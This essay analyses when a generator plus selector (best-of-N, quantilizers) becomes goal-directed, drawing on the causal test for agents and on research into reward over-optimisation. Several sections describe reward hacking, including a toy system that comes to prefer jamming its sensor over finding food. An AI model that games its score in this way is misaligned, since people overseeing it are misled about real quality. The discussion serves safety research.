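# When a generator plus a selector becomes an agent: threshold and continuum accounts

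## A generator, a selector and the question of agency

In a generate-and-select system, a generator proposes candidates, such as actions, texts, plans or programs, and a selector scores them and keeps one or some of them. The generator does not see how the selector will score its proposals. Together the two parts can produce results that would rarely happen by chance, even if neither part has a goal, and from outside the system can look as if it is trying to get those results. According to some accounts of agency, such a system becomes an agent once selection is strong enough. According to others, it becomes one by degrees, or selection alone never makes it one.

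### Many drafts, one answer

When a programmer asks a language model to fix a bug, a single answer may well fail. The programmer can instead have the model write ten, run the project's tests on each, and use the version that passes the most. The model is the generator, and the tests, together with the rule "keep the best", are the selector. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab built a similar system that samples ten pairs of a code edit and a test for each problem. It uses the model-written tests to narrow these to the three edits that pass the most, then runs a further selection step to arrive at the final edit. A person can also be the selector. The guide *How OpenAI uses Codex* recommends a feature of the company's coding tool that generates several responses to one task, from which the user picks the best.

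The feature's name, Best-of-N, is the general term for drawing N independent candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which five runs of a system score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Picking one run at random gives an expected score of 5.4, the mean. Picking two at random and keeping the better gives 7.1, the average of the higher score over all ten possible pairs. The expected score rises to 8.0 with three runs, 8.6 with four and 9 with all five. The runs are the same in every case, so the whole gain comes from choosing among them.

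Selection pressure measures how strongly the scores determine what the selector keeps. In best-of-N, there is no pressure at N = 1, because the selector keeps the only candidate whatever its score. The pressure grows with N, though each extra candidate tends to add less than the one before (1.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 in the example).

More candidates help only if the selector can recognise a good one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of drawing many samples from one model, distinguishes the chance that some sample is correct from the ability to pick it out. For programming problems, unit tests (short automatic checks of a program's behaviour) can identify correct samples. The study had fewer tools for checking answers to mathematical word problems, so it needed another way to choose among many conflicting answers. A generator that gives every possible text at least a tiny probability will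 eventually write the right one. With enough draws, success therefore depends almost entirely on the selector, and the source of its scores matters a great deal.

### Trying a candidate and judging it

An outcome-based selector scores candidates by trying them in the world, or in a faithful copy of it, while a fixed internal evaluator scores them without trying them. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) lists several scorers commonly used with best-of-N, including majority votes and reward models, which output a score for an answer. Many of these score a candidate by inspection alone.

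The difference is easiest to see where trials are slow. Some AI systems for machine-learning engineering write candidate programs, run each one to measure its performance, and keep the best. A single run can take hours. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced most of those runs with a model that reads two programs and outputs the probability that each would perform better. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. On 12,438 further pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models acting as judges. They also proved that a selector that runs nothing cannot beat the best decision its inputs already support, however long it reasons. Only a trial adds evidence, though it can be a short one, such as training a candidate on a small part of the data.

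So an evaluator like this one carries information about consequences, but only from earlier trials. If the world changes in a way that does not show in the evaluator's input, its scores stay the same, whereas an outcome-based selector's scores change with the results. Some selectors fall in between. The model-written tests in the Stanford system run the code, but whether passing them means the bug is gone depends on how well the model wrote the tests.

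Systems also differ in whether the selector's scores affect later candidates. A pure filter, such as plain best-of-N, acts once on finished candidates and changes neither them nor the generator. In the tree-search systems that Lee and colleagues studied, scores determine whether a new program beats the best so far and also guide the choice of which program to refine next, so later candidates depend on how earlier ones scored. Real systems often combine the two. The Stanford system revises its candidates over up to eight rounds, using feedback from running the code, before the final selection. Because its last stage filters the results of a process that already contains feedback, it is a poor test of what filtering contributes by itself.

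### The two-door example

A much simpler system shows what filtering alone contributes. Food is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. The generator makes N independent random guesses, each equally likely to be "left" or "right". The system tries each guess in a copy of the layout, with the food behind the same door. The selector keeps a guess that found food, or any guess if none did, and the system then opens that door in the original layout.

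The system fails only if every guess is wrong. Each guess is wrong with probability 1/2, and the guesses are independent, so all N are wrong with probability (1/2)^N. The chance of success is therefore

1 − (1/2)^N.

For N = 2 one can check this by listing the cases. Suppose the food is on the left. The two guesses are equally likely to be left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right, and three of those four pairs contain a "left" for the selector to keep.

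| Number of guesses, N | Chance that all are wrong | Chance of finding the food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |

At N = 10 the system finds the food in 1,023 of 1,024 cases, even though the generator guesses no better than it did at N = 1.

The success depends on the selector being outcome-based. Suppose we replace it with a fixed evaluator that always gives "left" the higher score. The system then opens the left door unless all N guesses are "right", so at N = 4 it goes left 93.75% of the time. But the food is on the left only half the time, so the chance of finding it stays at 0.5 for every N. Selection pressure is as high as before and makes the output just as predictable, but the selection no longer depends on where the food is.

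The example is also a pure filter, and a rather wasteful one. If the first guess finds nothing, the food must be behind the other door, but the generator makes its second guess without using that result. If all N guesses fail, they were all for the same empty door, and the system opens it anyway, whereas a person would switch doors after one miss.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes essentially the same arrangement with no fixed limit on the number of tries. Its imaginary Outcome Pump is a non-sentient device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If a user connects it to a coin and specifies heads, the coin comes up heads. Connected to the two doors, it would find the food. The resets can also be probabilistic. If the device resets time with probability 99% after heads and 1% after tails, the odds move from even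 to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In the essay's main story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user sets the device to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Yudkowsky uses the story to show how hard it is to state a wish completely. It also matters for the question of agency, because such an outcome can come about through resets that select among ordinary chance events, with no plan in the device and nothing in it that represents the route.

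### What counts as an agent

The word "agent" has several uses, and two of them could cause confusion here. In the AI industry it usually means a language model that uses tools and works through a task over many steps. Wang and colleagues use it that way, so each of their N candidates comes from something they already call an agent. That usage leaves open whether the larger system, which runs N of these and keeps one result, is itself an agent. In moral philosophy the word often implies consciousness or responsibility. The example of the two doors depends on neither, so we don't need to suppose that the system wants the food or would be to blame for going hungry.

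The relevant sense of agency is goal-directedness, which means acting as if trying to bring about a particular outcome. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues adopt this sense in the third post of their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, and apply it to bacteria, football teams and governments as well as to people. Because of the "as if", one can ask whether a system is goal-directed without first settling whether it has a mind.

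The question matters in practice because AI researchers have built safety proposals around the distinction between agents and other systems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. They require, among other things, that training never select among candidate predictors by the consequences of deploying them, because they worry that optimising for downstream outcomes introduces "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They accept that other people could still use the finished predictor as a component of an agentic system.

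Eric Drexler, by contrast, makes selection part of his proposal. He suggests that generative models produce many diverse plans, that separate critics help people choose among them, and that systems with bounded tasks carry out the chosen steps. He offers this as an alternative to a single, opaque agent that does everything, and he stresses that most of what the models generate is discarded. The two proposals are compatible, since Bengio and colleagues restrict how a predictor is developed and Drexler describes how to use models that already exist. The critics in Drexler's scheme also assess plans before they are carried out, whereas the selection that Bengio and colleagues rule out is based on real consequences. Still, if proposing and selecting can together amount to agency, an arrangement meant to avoid a unitary agent may be goal-directed as a whole, even if examining each part would not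 reveal it.

### Two questions and four answers

On a threshold account, a system becomes an agent at some definite point, while on a continuum account agency comes in degrees and there is no privileged place to draw the line. Whether such a point exists is easily confused with a separate question, whether selection alone counts towards agency at all or only in combination with something else.

An answer to one leaves the other open. A person might hold that agency comes in degrees and also that a pure filter has none of it, at N = 2 or at N = 2,000,000. Another might believe in a sharp line and think that the two-door system crosses it with the second guess. Four answers cover most of the ground:

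- Agency begins with any selection on outcomes. Once trials decide which guess the system acts on, its output depends on what the guesses would lead to, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions had different effects. The two-door system would then qualify from N = 2, the first point at which the selector has a choice.

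- Agency grows by degrees. MacDermott and colleagues take this view of agency in general, as do Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*; applied to the two doors, it would make the system somewhat more agentic at N = 4 than at N = 2, with no value of N at which agency arrives.

- Agency needs some added structure, such as repeated rounds, learning or a model of the world. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes one such addition: a non-agentic AI becomes agentic if somebody asks it how to achieve a goal and continuously feeds it the observations that follow from each action.

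- Filtering never amounts to agency. A filter only discards finished candidates, which is a different thing from steering events towards a result (Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* draws a distinction of this kind), so any goal in the two-door system belongs to whoever decided that food should count as success.

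## What stronger selection does to the output

If a system becomes an agent at some level of selection pressure, the change might be visible in its output. Best-of-N is a good test case because exact formulas describe its output at every N.

### The winner's rank

A candidate's score quantile is the share of the generator's candidates that score below it, so a candidate at quantile 0.9 beats 90% of them. If ties never occur, a random draw's quantile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of N draws lies below quantile u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. The derivative of this, N·u^(N−1), is the density of the winner's quantile. This density is flat at N = 1 and concentrates near quantile 1 as N grows. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out that at N = 64 about half of the winners come from the top 1% of candidates.

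The average of that density is

N/(N + 1),

which gives 0.5 at N = 1, 0.9 at N = 9 and 0.99 at N = 99. The same number also follows from a simpler argument. Draw one more candidate and compare it with the winner. Each of the N + 1 candidates is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the winner beats the newcomer N times out of N + 1. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this win rate is only an upper limit when candidates can tie. In the two-door example they tie often. If a tie counts as half a win, the system's win rate against a single random guess is 0.72 at N = 4, where the formula gives 0.8, and it never exceeds 0.75.

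A second quantity measures how far the whole output distribution has moved away from the generator's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one, and averages this over the system's outputs. In best-of-N the ratio at quantile u is N·u^(N−1), and its logarithm is log N + (N − 1)·log u. The average of log u over the winners is −1/N, so the divergence is

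log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms, this is 0 at N = 1, 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

The formula is exact if no two draws ever tie, as the derivation assumes. Many papers treated it as exact in general until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is tiny when the generator has a huge range of answers and N is modest. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", to which a model keeps giving the same few answers, the formula is already far from the true value at N = 20. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, like the two-door example with the food in a given position. The true divergence there cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, because selection can at most turn a probability of one half into certainty.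 At N = 10 the true divergence is 0.685, while the formula gives 1.4.

### A ceiling on every output

A selector can only return what the generator has proposed. If the generator produces some output with probability p on each draw, the chance that it appears at least once in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. So best-of-N selection makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the generator. This bound holds for any scoring rule, even one designed to do harm. If the generator proposes a dangerous plan once in a million draws, best-of-100 will output it at most once in 10,000 runs on average.

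Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a type of AI system around a ceiling of this sort. A system that only maximises a score may find solutions its operators never wanted. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, gives the example of a system that is assigned to win money on the stock market and causes a crash along the way. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks the generator's candidates and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest are never picked.

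A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same ceiling as best-of-N, but the two distributions differ. Best-of-N returns a mediocre candidate whenever all N draws are mediocre, whereas a quantilizer never returns one below its cut-off. At N = 10, the average quantile is therefore 0.91 for best-of-N and 0.95 for the matching quantilizer. One can build a quantilizer by drawing until a candidate reaches a fixed score, which takes 1/q draws on average. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure as "rewind-and-repeat". Taylor presented quantilizers as a framework for software agents, while engineers usually treat best-of-N as a sampling method. Since the two produce such similar outputs, one can hardly decide from the output distribution alone which of them deserves to be called an agent.

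Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a way to count the same kind of improbability in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. An outcome in the top 1/1,024 therefore counts as 10 bits. If p is calculated from the generator's own distribution, the best of N draws averages about log₂ N + 0.8 bits for large N. Each doubling of N adds roughly one bit, and hitting a 20-bit target reliably takes a few million draws. In the two-door example, finding the food counts as one bit and missing it counts as zero. The average is 1 − (1/2)^N bits, which stays below one bit however many guesses the system makes.

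The number of bits of optimisation attributed to a system depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several proposed measures, compares outcomes with a default distribution, such as the one expected if the system did nothing.

Nothing in these formulas marks a dividing point. Moving from N to N + 1 raises the average quantile by 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)), which shrinks smoothly as N grows. The divergence and the number of bits also grow smoothly. Only N = 1 is special, because it involves no selection. But Beirami and colleagues note that the formula for the output distribution still makes sense when N is any real number from 1 upwards, so a "best-of-1.1" would differ only slightly from the bare generator. Someone who holds a threshold account can put the line at the first trace of selection, or can base it on some fact about the system other than the strength of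 selection.

### Smooth curves that look like jumps

A generator plus a selector becomes gradually more likely to output a rare candidate as N, the number of draws, increases, but a person who tests only a few values of N may see what looks like a threshold. Suppose that a clever proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on each draw, and that the selector always picks it when it appears. The chance of finding it in N draws is 1 − 0.9999^N, which is about 1% at N = 100, 9.5% at N = 1,000, 63% at N = 10,000 and 99% at N = 50,000. The system seems unable to find the proof at N = 100 and almost always finds it at N = 50,000, though the generator and the selector are the same. Going from a 10% chance to a 90% chance takes about 22 times as many draws.

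One curve can contain several rises of this kind. Beirami and colleagues computed the divergence for a generator with 200 possible outputs, of which the best has probability 1 in 100,000, the second best 1 in 1,000 and the third best 1 in 10. The curve starts to level off, then climbs again around N = 1,000 and N = 100,000. Each climb occurs when a better output becomes likely to appear among the N samples, so its position depends on how rare that output is.

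A candidate that the generator can never produce has p = 0, so it stays absent however large N is. If the generator in the two-door example always guessed "left", the chance of finding food would still be one half after a million guesses. Selection alone can yield only candidates that the generator already has some chance of producing, including candidates that are themselves agents.

The choice of metric can also create a jump, for example when a tester asks the two-door system to find the food in ten separate layouts and counts only a perfect run.

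| Number of guesses, N | Finds the food in one layout | Finds it in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 52% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 96% |

The middle column, which also appeared in the earlier table, rises smoothly. In the right-hand column, the same system seems to have no ability at N = 1 and then gain it over the next few guesses.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In arithmetic, for instance, the share of exactly correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. But an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so steady gains in accuracy per digit can produce a sharp rise in the share of correct answers. When Schaeffer and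 his colleagues scored the same models by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement looked smooth.

Du, Zeng and colleagues gave a partial reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They plotted performance against pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) instead of model size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous metrics. So a metric can produce a jump, but an observed jump may have another cause. The cause is easier to identify with best-of-N, because one can calculate the underlying probabilities and check whether they jump.

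### When more selection makes the result worse

So far, "better" has meant "ranked higher by the selector". When the selector's score is an imperfect measure of what people want, true quality can rise and then fall as N grows, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. This change from rising to falling looks more like a real dividing point than anything in the formulas above.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for later experiments. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, used these to select among N answers, and scored the selected answers with the large model. As N grew, the small models' scores kept rising, while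 true quality, as measured by the large model, peaked and then declined. True quality followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. With more draws, a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates, and the loss from missing one shrinks roughly as 1/N. But more draws also bring in rarer outputs, on which the score may be badly wrong, and in the worst case this loss grows with the square root of N. In their experiments they generated 20,000 answers per problem. On grade-school mathematics, with the same generator (Phi-3-Mini) and N = 8,192 throughout, the result depended heavily on which reward model did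 the scoring:

| Size of the reward model | Change in accuracy compared with the generator alone |
|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% |

How good best-of-N looks also depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) evaluates the method by how often its answer beats another one, rather than by expected reward, and reaches a more favourable conclusion.

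Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. They call the peak in the second pattern the hacking threshold. To look for it, they trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, in some runs with 25% noise in the labels, and had them score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where true quality rose and then fell, they could locate the threshold and stop strengthening selection there. Where the score was at odds with true quality throughout, it was best not to select at all.

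Some scoring errors do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate, which leaves the ranking, and therefore best-of-N's choice, unchanged. Gui and colleagues give a more general rule, based on the curve of candidates' average true quality against their score quantile. As N grows, the true quality of best-of-N's output can change direction no more often than this curve does, and if the curve never turns down, neither does the output's quality. Khalaf and colleagues had concluded that true quality turns at most once, but the later rule allows more turns if the score is reliable in some ranges and misleading in others. A defect that affects only the top fraction δ of candidates has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, by the same arithmetic as in the rare proof example.

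Declines were uncommon on real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. In six, all involving writing code, the top eighth of candidates by score was worse than the average candidate. Only one showed a clear rise and fall, with correctness peaking at N = 2 and falling 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. In three others, selection did harm from the first extra draw. However, a pool of 32 answers cannot rule out a decline at larger N, for the reason just given.

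Where the peak falls can depend on small features of the score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of answer have bell-shaped score distributions, and correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. At small N the higher average wins. At large N the wider spread does, because extreme scores come mostly from incorrect answers. The changeover comes at roughly

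N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, N* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25 instead, N* is about 3,000.

Training the score on more comparisons also lets stronger selection keep improving the output. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the score. They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons and three sizes of reward model. Beyond a divergence of about log M, the score provides little information to guide further selection, which risks exploiting the score's errors.

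### What the turning point marks

A small change to the two-door example produces a turning point with nothing hidden. Suppose a sensor in the copy scores each guess, with 0 for no food and 1 for food. Once in 10,000 draws the generator proposes neither door but "jam the sensor", which gives a reading of 2 and finds no food. The other draws are split evenly between left and right. The system now finds the food only if no draw is "jam" and at least one names the right door, which has probability

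0.9999^N − 0.49995^N.

This peaks at 99.86% when N = 13. It then falls to 90% at N = 1,000, 37% at N = 10,000 and under 1% at N = 50,000.

The peak at N = 13 depends on which candidates the generator happens to produce and which of them are scored wrongly, so it probably doesn't mark the point at which the system becomes an agent. With a sensor that cannot jam, success would rise towards 100% without a peak. If the peak marked the start of agency, the system with that sensor would never become an agent, which is hard to believe because the generator, the number of draws and the rule "keep the highest score" would all be the same.

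Experiments support this reading. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, changing the reward model was enough to turn a loss into a gain at the same N. Gao and colleagues varied the generator instead, and found that versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Gui and colleagues kept a fixed pool of 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and changed only the input that one reward model used to score them. When the model was given both the question and the answer, true quality peaked at N = 64, with no statistically clear decline afterwards. With the answer alone, it peaked at N = 4, and correctness then dropped by 6 percentage points. The altered input format may have caused part of this drop, since the drop was no longer clear when they masked the question but kept the usual format.

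A turning point still matters to a theory of agency because it separates two descriptions of what the system does. At N = 13, "it gets food" and "it gets a high sensor reading" describe the system almost equally well. At N = 50,000 only the second fits, and it fits very well, because the reading keeps rising after success with the food has collapsed. An observer who had credited the system with the goal of finding food would have to revise that goal, and a measure such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) would give different results for the two goals. But the system does not become more or less of an agent when the descriptions separate, because it has been selecting for the sensor reading since N = 2.

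## The causal test: does the output adapt when its consequences change?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al.) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of acting, if their actions had different effects. This definition might draw a sharp line between agents and other systems even if selection pressure does not. Watching a system behave normally is not enough to tell whether it meets the definition, because that depends on what the system would do in circumstances that may never arise.

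Kenton and colleagues' example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock and the firm may both achieve the best possible result, but only the firm's behaviour depends on its consequences. A finished thermostat fails the test for the same reason as the rock, although they count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

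An earlier definition, by Orseau and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if assuming an objective makes its behaviour much shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock could meet this definition, and that a system with a single two-way choice has hardly any behaviour to compress. The second objection applies to the two-door system, whose output is always "left" or "right". An experiment that changes the consequences works even for an output this simple.

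### The mouse on the ice

The main worked example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75, and on the other side otherwise. A piece of cheese lies on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

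0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the mouse chooses left, the probability is 0.3, so right is better. If q falls to 0.1, left becomes better. Left is also better if q stays at 0.9 but p falls to 0.25, because the mouse then usually slides to the side it did not choose.

The causal model of this situation has three object-level variables, which describe a single run: the mouse's choice, its final position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism variable is p for the position, q for the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. Causal models of physical systems usually treat mechanisms as independent, since making the ice more slippery does not move the cheese. But the mouse's decision rule depends on both p and q. Arrows between mechanism variables represent this dependence.

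A change tests for agency only if it comes before the mouse settles on a decision rule and the mouse can find out about it. If an experimenter moves the cheese then, the mouse can adopt a different rule. If the experimenter moves it afterwards, in one run and without warning, the mouse goes the old way and misses the cheese. In practice, the experimenter could make the same change in every run, let the mouse learn from earlier runs, and record its choices once they have settled.

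Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure that needs no prior knowledge of which variable is a decision or what the decision is for. The first algorithm takes each pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, and varies one of the pair. If the distribution of the other one changes under any setting, the algorithm draws an arrow. It then marks some of the arrows between mechanisms as "terminal". An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

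- V's mechanism still responds after the experimenter has cut off all of W's effects on other variables. This picks out things that matter for their own sake.
- V's mechanism stops responding once the experimenter has cut off all of V's effects. This picks out responses that occur because of their consequences.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's decision rule is terminal. The first condition holds because nothing in the model depends on getting the cheese. The second holds because a mouse whose choice had no effect on its position would have no reason to change its rule. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop responding to how slippery the floor was if its chance of cheese no longer depended on its position.

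A second algorithm uses the diagram to label the variables. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, and a utility (something an agent pursues for its own sake) if its mechanism has an outgoing one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The algorithm therefore labels the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as the mouse's utility. The position is neither, even though the mouse takes the ice into account.

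### Rewiring the doors

The two-door system also needs three object-level variables: where the food is, which door the system outputs, and whether it finds the food. The mechanism for finding the food is the wiring of the doors, which determines what each door opens onto. The mechanism for the output is how the system's choice depends on the food's location. Under the ordinary wiring, the system outputs the door that leads to the food with probability 1 − 2^(−N).

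Now rewire the doors, in the copies as well as in the original, so that each opens onto what is behind the other. A guess that names the door with food behind it now finds nothing in the trial. The selector keeps such a guess only if all N guesses named that door, which has probability 2^(−N). The gap between the two probabilities is

1 − 2^(1−N).

| Number of guesses, N | Chance of naming the door with food behind it, ordinary wiring | The same chance, rewired | Gap |
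|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.875 |

The chance of getting the food is 1 − 2^(−N) under both wirings, because the output changes along with the doors. If the experimenter instead rewires only the original doors, after the trials are over, the output cannot change. At N = 4, the system still names the door with food behind it 93.75% of the time but gets the food only 6.25% of the time.

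The trials therefore play the same role for this system as earlier runs do for the mouse. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case, a bandit algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards. Its choice in the second round depends on the reward in the first. If a modeller leaves the first round out of the diagram, that dependence appears as an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the choice's mechanism. Leaving the trials out of the two-door diagram has the same effect, but a modeller who included every trial as a separate variable could reach a different verdict. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the general point that verdicts about agency depend on such modelling choices.

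A commenter on the post announcing Kenton and colleagues' work objects that there is no clear boundary between object-level and mechanism variables, because a person can change policy in response to a single event. The boundary is fairly clear for the two-door system, which can adapt to a change made before its trials but not to one made after. The objection is harder to answer for a system that interleaves trying and acting, because no single moment separates the two.

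The last step is to check that the arrow from the wiring to the output is terminal. Nothing in the model depends on finding the food, so the first condition holds. To test the second, we make the food independent of the choice, so that it turns up with some fixed probability whichever door the system opens. The scores then carry no information about the guesses. If the selector breaks ties at random, the output is equally likely to be "left" or "right", whether the food turns up 10% or 90% of the time. The output's response has disappeared, so the second condition also holds and the arrow is terminal. From N = 2 onwards, the algorithms therefore label the output as a decision and finding the food as its utility.

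This last step can fail because of how the selector breaks ties. Suppose it breaks them in favour of "left". With either wiring this makes no difference, because two guesses can tie only if they name the same door. But when the food is independent of the choice, different guesses can tie. At N = 2 the output is "left" 75% of the time if food always turns up, and 62.5% if it turns up in half the trials at random. The output now varies with how often food turns up, even though the choice has no effect, so the arrow fails the second condition and the algorithms find no decision. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that an agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good decision rules. For a simple device, however, a tie-breaking rule that never affects its ordinary behaviour can determine whether the algorithms find a decision, so the gap under rewiring is more reliable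 evidence.

### A selector that never opens a door

Replacing the trials with the fixed evaluator that always prefers "left" removes the gap. Rewiring the doors doesn't change the evaluator's scores, so the output is the same under both wirings for any N.

The contrast is sharper if the food is always on the left. At N = 4, the outcome-based selector and the fixed evaluator then both find the food 93.75% of the time, with the same distribution of outputs. After the rewiring, the outcome-based system usually opens the right door and does as well as before. The system with the fixed evaluator still usually opens the left door and finds the food 6.25% of the time, so its earlier success was like the rock's. Both systems have the same generator and the same N, so the test measures something other than selection pressure.

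The analysis is less simple when the evaluator learns. Kenton and colleagues analyse actor-critic systems, a standard design in reinforcement learning. An "actor" chooses the action that a "critic" rates most highly, and the critic learns to predict the actual reward. If the effects of the actions change while the experimenter holds the critic fixed, the actor carries on as before. If the critic can adjust, its ratings change and so do the actor's choices. The algorithms therefore identify two agents, an actor whose utility is the critic's rating and a critic whose utility is accurate prediction. Neither has the reward itself as its utility, although the pair seems to pursue it.

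Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser diagram, with a single agent that maximises the reward, would also be accurate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, proved this for a simple version of the system by showing that the coarse and detailed models give matching predictions under every intervention that carries over from one to the other. So a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has, and the case for agency in generate-and-select systems depends on this being possible.

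They also proved a result in the other direction for "non-trivial" agents, which must behave differently in at least two contexts. This requirement is needed because any variable counts as an agent if it is assigned a constant utility, which makes every action equally good. Under certain technical conditions, a decision made up of several parts cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of those parts has a mechanism that responds to changes in other mechanisms. This applies to a random generator with a fixed evaluator, however large N is. It does not apply to the outcome-based system, because the wiring of the copies changes with the wiring of the original doors.

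Many current systems use a model to select among candidates. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model chooses each action from four or eight candidates as an AI agent works through a task. Compared with uniform random selection, it more often picks actions such as editing a file or running a test, and less often picks actions that only inspect. This preference for certain kinds of action might persist even if they stopped helping. To pass a rewiring test, the selector would need signs of the change to reach its input, for example through the results of earlier actions.

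### The first trace of selection

N can only take whole values, so the jump from N = 1 to N = 2 might hide a more gradual change. To check, keep N = 2 and let the selector use the scores with probability s, choosing at random otherwise. The chance of naming the door with food behind it is then

0.75s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.25s

with the ordinary wiring, and 0.5 − 0.25s after rewiring. The gap is 0.5s, which grows steadily from zero.

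The result of the test does not depend on how strong the selection is. The first algorithm draws an arrow whenever two distributions differ, however slightly, so it classifies the output as a decision at any s above zero. A selector that uses the scores once in a thousand runs gets the same result as one that always uses them, and raising N from two to a million makes no difference. The causal test therefore supports a threshold account, but any selection at all is enough to cross the threshold. It does not support the idea that a system becomes an agent only once selection is strong.

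One can defend this result by separating agency from competence, since a mouse that adapts clumsily to a change in the ice is still adapting. But at s = 0.001 the system is almost indistinguishable from a coin toss, and we learn very little about how it will behave by grouping it with the firm rather than the rock. We learn much more from the size of the gap. Whatever one decides about the word "agent", predicting or controlling such a system requires a measure of degree, such as the one MacDermott and colleagues developed.

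### What the theorem covers

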